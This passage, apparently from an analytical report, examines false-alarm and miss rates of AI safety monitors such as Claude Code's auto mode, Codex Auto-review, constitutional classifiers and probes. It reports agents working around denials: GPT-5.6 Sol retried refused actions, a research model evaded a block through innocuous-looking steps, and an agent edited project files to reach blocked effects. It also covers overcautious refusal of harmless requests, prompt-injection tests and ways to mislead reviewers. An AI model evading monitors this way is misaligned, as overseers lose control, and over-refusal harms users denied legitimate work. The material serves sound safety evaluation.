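How much a false alarm disrupts the user also depends on which rule triggered it. For most rules, the user can clear the block by explicitly asking for the exact action, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo." The built-in rule against sending data outside the company has no such exception, so if it blocks a legitimate transfer, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

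### The test with 1,053 people

By August, Anthropic was preparing to make auto mode the default for most individual and team customers. To compare the classifier with human review, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

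Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

If a person had also reviewed every command, the classifier and the reviewer together would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small because testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

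Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to present the dangerous command. If testers who clicked through requests quickly also reached more of them, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

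The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects, because the code wasn't theirs and mistakes wouldn't affect them, though they knew they were being evaluated. The 75-percentage-point gap is large enough that the classifier would probably still beat hurried human review in ordinary work. It may not beat a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

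The study reports no false-alarm rate for either side, so it doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The nearest figure is the 0.4% from March, but Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

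Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, however, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm than auto mode sessions even if auto mode prevented no harm.

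The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurred across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, mostly over minor matters, the figures of 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual mode would correspond to the same overall rate of serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode or the number of sessions behind the percentages.

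Anthropic's productivity figure has a similar weakness. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more sets of code changes, but programmers who use agents heavily may also be the first to adopt a mode that interrupts them less. Assigning the two modes at random would address both problems. Both groups could keep the classifier's protection if, for example, Anthropic ran it in both and asked for human approval in only one.

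### Outside attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested how often auto mode misses attacks by inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether the new version also blocked more harmless actions.

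A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections at Anthropic's request, attempting each of 72 scenarios ten times. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average of recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic's agents were clearly harder to attack than OpenAI's, and Anthropic presents this as a good result for auto mode, but almost all of the resistance came from the models. If each of three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, only about two attacks succeeded without the monitor, so it had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI's monitor reduced successful attacks by about 69%, so the test gives more evidence that monitoring helps for Codex than for Claude Code. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated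 its monitor before Anthropic published the results.

### What is known about false alarms since March

Anthropic has not published a newer false-alarm rate to go with these tests. On October 22, 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on individual and team plans, but the announcement did not include a false-alarm rate either. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for new versions of Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

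In customer reports, Vorwerck states that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and one team at Gusto found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its session records since mid-May. Anthropic treats the Gusto figure as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure includes both correct and false denials, so at most about 10% of the team's sessions contained a false alarm. At the March false-alarm rate, false alarms alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions.

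### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's monitor for Codex, called Auto-review, checks a smaller part of the agent's work. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands but has no network access by default. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits. In auto-review mode, a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve these requests.

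Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox and asked for approval for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, about once every 14 actions, instead of 3 times.

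Codex recovered without help after more than half of the denials, which supports and helps quantify Anthropic's argument that retries cause little disruption. A substantial share of the denials still ended with a question to the user. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were false alarms.

In a separate measurement that comes closer to a false-alarm rate, Auto-review agreed with 99.1% of the approvals users gave in March 2026 and would have refused the other 0.9%. If users were always right, that would be the false-alarm rate for reviewed requests. But some of those refusals may have been right, because tired users also approve dangerous actions.

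The refusals make up only 0.07% of all actions, including those in the sandbox. Anthropic's 0.4% lies between the two figures, but it isn't clear whether its 10,000 actions include those that skip the classifier, so the published rates don't show which product interrupts good work more often.

The detection figures are just as hard to compare, because OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic overeager actions and Anthropic tested its classifier on real ones. Auto-review refused 90.3% and Anthropic's classifier refused 83%. Anthropic's classifier did better on synthetic cases of data leaks, at 94.3%. In OpenAI's tests with prompt injections, Auto-review refused 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the missed cases were mostly not serious and researchers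 often agreed with Auto-review.

The two companies' monitors read different material. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees the agent's messages to the user and the results of its commands, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check whether a job belongs to the user, which Anthropic's classifier can't do from the commands alone. But it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to influence it. In security tests, OpenAI found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. No published experiment varies only what the monitor reads, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

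### What agents do after a denial

After a denial, Codex must find a substantially safer route or ask the user. Auto-review interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews within a turn (the agent's work on one user message). Because the second limit counts only recent reviews, occasional false alarms don't add up over a long task as they do towards Anthropic's limit of 20. At a refusal rate of 0.9%, Codex would get about one false alarm per 111 harmless requests, far below ten in 50.

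A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers the approval but can refuse again if company policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

Returning a denial to the agent is safe only if the agent doesn't try to get around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that began just after Auto-review had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by attempting a very similar action, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on it.

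That 5% matters more after a correct alarm than after a false one, because each further attempt at a dangerous action gives the monitor another chance to miss it, while a retry after a false alarm may only complete legitimate work. A limit on repeated denials therefore protects against misses, though it sometimes stops good work.

### A monitor for whole sessions

Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's internal use of a research model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model got around a block through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI had not seen such failures in its pre-deployment tests, so it paused access to the model.

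The company then turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that checks the whole session so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. If the monitor finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

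A pause preserves the agent's progress, so it is much less disruptive than a restart. It is still more disruptive than an automatic retry because the work waits for a person, who may have to understand hours of activity before deciding whether the alarm was right. If false alarms were frequent, approval fatigue could return, and a user who had dismissed ten alarms might resume the session after the eleventh without looking closely.

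Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity, but it gives no counts. The model didn't always repeat the same behaviour in the replays, and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly.

The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out and did little damage, but a monitor should ideally catch such an action whether or not it fails.

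The replays covered only situations that had gone wrong, so they could not measure false alarms on good sessions. OpenAI says the first version was "deliberately conservative" and that it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This implies that false alarms were common enough to need attention, but the company doesn't say how common they were or how much they have fallen. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

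### The same monitor for customers

In September 2026, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers who use GPT-6 Astra. Unlike auto mode's classifier and Auto-review, the monitor reads the model's private reasoning as well as its actions. It runs alongside the agent without holding each action for approval, so it delays good runs only when it raises a false alarm. However, a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes.

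The system card gives some idea of how the monitor's threshold would affect the number of interruptions. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, had Astra produce the next stretch of work in a simulation, and graded the results for misaligned behaviour. The monitor raised flags of severity 3 or higher on 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and flags of severity 1 or 2 on 13.62%. If it intervened at every flag, it would interrupt about one task in seven. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the flags were correct, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate.

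Severity 4, the highest level, is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Apart from synthetic tests of the monitor, every severity-4 flag so far has been a false alarm. This is expected when real cases are so rare that nobody has yet observed one, and it doesn't mean that the monitor would miss one. But an automatic shutdown at this level would so far have stopped sessions only by mistake.

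OpenAI describes the thresholds for customers as conservative but gives no false-alarm rate for them either. The effect of a false alarm depends on the product. In some products, the user can read an explanation, review the agent's actions and resume the session with the monitor still active. A session run through OpenAI's API can't resume after the monitor stops it. Privacy commitments also prevent OpenAI from giving a detailed explanation in every case, so some customers may lose a session without learning whether the alarm was justified.

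## Production figures on blocked and rerouted requests in chat assistants

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT take requests on almost any subject, and their safety monitors have to pick out the few that could help someone do serious harm. The monitor is usually a classifier, which can examine the request, the answer as it is being written, or the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while writing). When the monitor raises an alarm, the system refuses the request, stops the answer partway, or sends the request to another model.

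Outcomes are much harder to observe with a chat assistant than with a robot or a coding agent. A dropped pot is a visible failure, and tests can show that a code change is broken. If an assistant explains how to purify a toxin, any harm happens later and elsewhere, and the developer may never hear of it. After a refusal, nobody knows what the user would have done with the answer. Developers therefore can't count recoveries and disruptions. They also can't reset the conversation to a point before the user read something dangerous.

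Operators of chat assistants write rules about which content is too dangerous and count how often the monitor fires. Most published figures are shares of traffic that the monitor refused or rerouted. These shares include correct interventions, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic that was wrongly refused or rerouted.

### Training examples from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitors Anthropic developed to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers generated most of the training examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about forbidden and permitted content. For example, the rules forbid purifying restricted chemicals but permit explaining high-school chemistry.

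A language model not trained to refuse writes requests covering every rule in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Automated steps translate and reword these examples and add known styles of attack. Sharma and colleagues also mix in harmless requests from contractors. They found that the half of the constitution describing permitted content was essential for limiting false alarms, because it supplies harmless examples close to the forbidden ones.

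One classifier checks the request. A second reads the answer as it is generated and, after each token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, generation stops.

The first version was designed to put security first and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. They aimed to catch the most attacks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On single-turn requests they allowed up to 5%.

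This version covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of the attacks, while the assistant alone refused 14%. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Answering with this version took 23.7% more compute.

It was larger for questions about chemistry. The range of weapons covered also matters. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the broader set of weapons, they reported a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

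### A much cheaper design

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together. This made the monitor harder to evade but increased its compute use by 50%, so they added a less compute-intensive check that runs first.

The check that uses less computation is a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers from the assistant's own layers by learned weights and adds up the results. The assistant has already computed those numbers, so the probe needs very little extra work. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

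Like the robot monitors that learn from whole runs, the probe trains on one label for each complete answer, so a harmless opening can count as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position t in an answer by

weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)),

where z is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and the sum runs over all positions s. A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. As with Park and colleagues' comparison of peaks, the probe can leave a harmless opening at a low score, and in a harmless answer the largest penalty falls on the most confident false signal.

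In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a monitor would do without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second check cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

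| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious breaches found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in compute is clear, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own test the older design refused only 0.073%. They had set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a much stricter limit than the one Sharma and colleagues used, which probably explains much of the difference. The final design also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

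The units may also differ. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues define their rate as a share of queries. If each conversation contained eight queries and refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would be about 0.4% per conversation, close to the 2025 figure.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a probe has two thresholds and sends the cases that fall between them to a larger model. The larger the share of these cases, the more computing the larger model adds. Letting the probe settle clear cases alone saves money, but the larger model never checks a harmless request that the probe confidently misjudges. The choice of training data is therefore important, and the training set includes "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues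 had found that their own probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### A small rate on 100 million requests

If an assistant received 100 million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 of them were wrongly blocked or rerouted. The traffic figure is illustrative and doesn't come from any company's reports.

If another 100 requests were dangerous and the monitor caught 95 of them, about 99.9% of its alarms would be false. Reviewing one day's alarms at one minute each would take almost 1,700 hours, so it is hardly possible to pause each flagged request for a human reviewer. A coding agent can pause and ask the user at the keyboard, but a chat assistant can't leave the decision to its user, because the user is the one under suspicion.

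Small differences between designs also add up at this volume. Moving from the exchange classifier to the probe-based system would cut the monitor's computation by a factor of about 40 but add about 12,000 refusals a day.

### A weaker model instead of a refusal

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The same happens when the classifier flags possible distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

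When a request is rerouted to an older model, a false alarm can make the answer worse, but the user still gets one. For many questions the user may lose nothing, because the older model would have answered just as well. Rerouting still provides protection if the older model lacks the dangerous ability or has adequate safeguards of its own.

But a milder response also makes it easier to accept more alarms. If a fallback bothers a user a tenth as much as a refusal, and the monitor fires on 20 times as many harmless requests, the total burden doubles. Anthropic did accept many more alarms. It set the safeguards conservatively to release the model sooner, and had Fable fall back on most questions about biology and chemistry. The 5% average is therefore a poor guide to what individual users experienced, since a biologist would have met a fallback on most work questions and someone drafting letters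 may never have seen one.

*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a press report from the weeks after the launch, lists bug reports about safeguards set off by harmless messages and by a request for help with a security architect's résumé. It also quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who wrote that the word "cancer" had triggered the biology safeguard. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. These reports show that obvious false alarms occurred, but not how often, because users who got a normal answer had no reason to report it.

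### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic then accepted still more false alarms. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. It also says the technique had exposed only routine defensive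 work that weaker models could do. If so, programmers got more false alarms for little direct gain in security, although the change also helped bring the model back for everyone.

What Anthropic counts as a false alarm is narrower than the definition used for robots and agents. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
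- They should also block high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems.
- They allow many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still block a large fraction.
- They should allow benign uses, such as debugging and applying security updates, and Anthropic regards blocks here as likely false positives.

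Blocking a request from a penetration tester with a signed contract is a false intervention if judged by the outcome, because the tester would do no harm with the answer. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier still worked correctly. Better training can't remove errors of this kind, because an honest tester and an attacker may type the same words. Anthropic also writes that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

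### Reductions of 85% and 60%

In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

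If the tests used the same mix of requests before and after, most of the earlier fallbacks were on questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. The company checked that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the classifier being more accurate and how much from it being more permissive.

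Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure probably reflects the August improvement rather than a new one, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

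The 60% reduction needs similar caution because it partly reflects a change in the rules. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes it as a reduction in false positives and quotes Anthropic's explanation that it came partly from allowing the model to search for software vulnerabilities. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions had triggered the cybersecurity classifier and 15 of those involved searching for vulnerabilities, allowing the searches would cut alarms by 30% even if the classifier became no more accurate. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to be triggered than those of Opus 5.

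The starting rate also can't be worked out from these reductions. A 60% cut could take the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% or from 0.5% to 0.2%. On the illustrative 100 million harmless requests a day, that would leave either 2 million or 200,000 false alarms.

Companies have a commercial incentive to reduce false alarms. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. A drawback of looking for the errors is that somebody has to examine real conversations. At Fable's launch, Anthropic required all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, to be stored for 30 days, and said one reason was to reduce false positives.

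### Notices, settings and bills

A fallback harms the user less if it is visible and easy to reverse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers Opus 5 and the later Opus 5.5, a notice appears when the model changes and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses after an alarm and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

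One alarm can still affect a whole conversation. After a switch, the weaker model stays selected until the user changes it back, much as the simple controller in the traditional Simplex design stays in control after one alarm. Switching back may not help, because the classifier rereads the conversation, which still contains the message that triggered it. The classifier also reads files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent looks for another route after a block, but in a chat the user has to find one.

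A false alarm can also cost the customer money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before producing any answer. These are requests flagged for biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. Anthropic charges for them to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and says that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. Cybersecurity is not among them, so its rate must be higher, but Anthropic gives no number for any category.

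Notices of a switch between models have not always reached the people who needed them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. People who tested Fable 5 through Claude Code had to search the logs to learn which answers came from Opus 4.8. Through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, an alarm produced a plain refusal unless the customer had set up a fallback. The June press report also says that Anthropic chose to hide interventions against the development of rival models. Anthropic now says that all fallbacks for Opus 5.5 are visible, including those for work on rival models.

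### Rerouting whole accounts at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a similar system in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong cybersecurity skills. The system sends high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026).

The early checks could affect a whole account. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says affected account holders can regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining an access programme, and that the company plans to move to checks on single requests in most cases. If a programmer sends 500 requests a week and five are wrongly flagged as suspicious, rerouting the account would give the programmer a weaker model for all 500 requests instead of only those five.

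When OpenAI began rerouting requests, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool told users about it. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other apps within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that "your choice is not really your choice", and an announcement quoted there promised notices with a link to the access programme. Silent rerouting makes false alarms harder to count, because a user who sees only a worse answer may blame the model and not report an error.

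*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) advises programmers who suspect they were wrongly flagged to check which model name the tool returns, report the error through its feedback command and reword recent prompts that touch on security. OpenAI responds more harshly on the API, where it may temporarily revoke access to its cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then return an error. If a company's product depends on the model, one false alarm could interrupt service to many customers.

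### Access for verified professionals

Verification establishes who is making a request and for what purpose, which the classifier can't determine from the request itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the company's programme as a way to speed up defensive work while strengthening the safeguards for everyone else. It describes three routes to access. Individuals verify their identity online, businesses ask their OpenAI representative, and security researchers can apply to an invitation-only tier with more permissive models. OpenAI is moving to checks on single requests partly because it recognises that the programme may not suit everyone.

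Anthropic runs separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The life sciences programme gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research, with looser safeguards on biology. This can remove many false alarms for a pharmaceutical company without changing the classifier for the public. It helps less when someone with a legitimate question has no qualifying employer, such as a student or an independent researcher. It also makes the vetting a target for anyone who can pose as a professional.

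Anthropic's cybersecurity programme offers verified users Opus 5 with fewer restrictions but does not yet include Opus 5.5. A security team that wants the newer model has to accept the public safeguards, including a fallback to Opus 4.8 for penetration testing requests.

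## Tests of one monitor across many users and tasks

Most users of a general-purpose assistant share one monitor and one threshold, although verified access gives some professionals looser safeguards. Error rates measured on one mix of people and tasks may not hold for another, because conditions can change, the same action can be allowed for one person and forbidden for another, and work that is normal for one group can look like a problem in another. Even if error rates are identical, the same monitor can help users whose runs often fail and hurt users whose runs rarely fail.

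### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE, a monitor that reads a robot policy's internal activity, under conditions that differed from those used to train the monitor and set its threshold. The simulation tests used LIBERO-Plus, an altered version of the LIBERO tasks. On a real arm, the changes included new objects, clutter, different lighting and new starting positions.

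To address this, they alter the familiar tasks in advance by adding irrelevant objects to the scene or rewording the instruction (for example, "lift the bowl" instead of "pick up the bowl"). They then run the policy again on the altered tasks and add these runs to both the training and calibration data.

Rajaprakash and colleagues report F1 scores but not separate false-alarm and detection rates. For π0 in simulation, the false-alarm rate can be worked out, because the monitor caught practically every failure at every threshold. With failure prevalence p and full detection, the false-alarm rate is

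f = 2p·(1 − F1) / ((1 − p)·F1).

π0 failed 35.7% of its LIBERO-Plus runs, which gives these estimates.

| Intended limit on false alarms | Original SAFE | With the altered runs added |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 15% | about 7% |
| 5% | about 20% | about 10% |
| 10% | about 27% | about 13% |

The remedy roughly halves the false alarms, but they still exceed the limit. Full detection at every threshold is also a little suspicious, because a monitor that mainly tracked elapsed time could achieve it.

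On the real arm, π0's monitor had the opposite problem and missed most failures. At an intended limit of 10%, the original SAFE had an F1 score of 0.169. About 58% of the test runs failed, so whatever its false-alarm rate, the monitor must have caught only 9% to 16% of failures. With the altered runs added, that range rises to between 18% and 31%. Averaged over all thresholds, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run would have scored 0.73. This gap shows that the monitor still missed many failures. It doesn't make flagging every run a good strategy, because doing so always scores well on F1 when most runs fail.

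A change of conditions can therefore make a monitor either too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and a developer who doesn't know which to expect can't adjust the threshold in advance to compensate. Some of the improvement on the real arm may come from having more data. The original SAFE had 14 successful runs for calibration there, too few for a 5% limit, and the remedy made 9 more available.

The remedy took 62 extra runs on the real arm for π0 alone, 47 of which failed. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added new lighting, coloured tabletops and further rewordings, the monitor generally did worse than with just extra objects and simple paraphrases. They acknowledge that the method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee and may fail on changes that nobody thought to include.

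### The same action with and without permission

Whether a software agent's action is a mistake can depend on who asked for it. It is fine for an agent to cancel a stuck computing job that belongs to the user but harmful to cancel a colleague's, and the two commands may differ by one letter.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark they built from 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many items they cover, and whether they concern a test system or a production system. For instance, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" permits cancelling one particular job, but not others with nearly the same name. A fixed rule determines which items each request covers. Claude Opus applied the rule to every action that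 changed something, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions counted | Over-reaching actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. In this test the folder also held the lists of jobs, services and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited one of these lists instead, which had the same effect. Most coding projects don't work like this, but the missing check matters for those that keep the settings of live systems in project files.

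These rates are far worse than the 17% and 0.4% that Anthropic published, but they measure different things. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from its employees' ordinary work, most of which raises no question of permission, whereas AmPermBench consists almost entirely of borderline requests. If such requests made up 1% of ordinary actions and the classifier wrongly blocked 19.8% of them, the overall false-alarm rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the 19.8% and 0.4% figures can both be right.

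The two miss rates differ in what counts as a miss. Anthropic's 17% covers only overeager actions that somebody had noticed. AmPermBench counts every action beyond what the user permitted, including those that never reach the classifier and those that a busy user might not notice. Ji and colleagues say the rates aren't directly comparable. The AmPermBench rate is the better guide for someone who gives vague instructions about shared systems, and Anthropic's is better for routine coding. Both rates are for auto mode as it was in spring 2026.

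Even within AmPermBench, the classifier wrongly blocked 9.2% of permitted actions on test systems but 34.8% on production systems, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. An engineer responsible for production would therefore see almost four times the false-alarm rate of a colleague who works on test systems. Ji and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and note that the agent retried some blocked commands one by one, which inflates the count of false alarms.

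The agent completed only slightly more tasks safely with the permission checks (42 of 128) than without them (38). With one run per task, this difference could easily be chance.

The classifier may do badly here because it doesn't read the results of commands, where the agent would learn who owns a job. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies on how drastic a command looks. It seldom flagged commands that deleted one specific branch belonging to someone else, but it examined commands that deleted several at once.

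Monitors do much better when their input states the permission explicitly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented monitors with the same operation in four contexts, two where it was allowed and two where it wasn't. A refund, for example, is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. A monitor that has only learned to flag refunds gets half of these cases wrong. Two of the eight monitors judged all 160 test cases correctly: the general language model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model built to apply written policies.

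A harder test used 1,215 requests under formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly denied 10 of 767 permitted requests and wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden ones. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 permitted requests. It refused one employee access to an expense claim she had submitted, because it missed that submitting a claim also gives the right to view it.

Some false alarms happen because the monitor doesn't use information the user has already given. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), 22 runs had false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in an ordinary message, but the monitor checked only a list of approved recipients.

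### Groups hidden in an average

An average false-alarm rate of 5% can hide differences between users and between kinds of run. If the rate is 1% for nine users in ten and 41% for the tenth, and each makes 20 good runs a week, most users see a false alarm about once every five weeks, while the tenth sees about eight a week.

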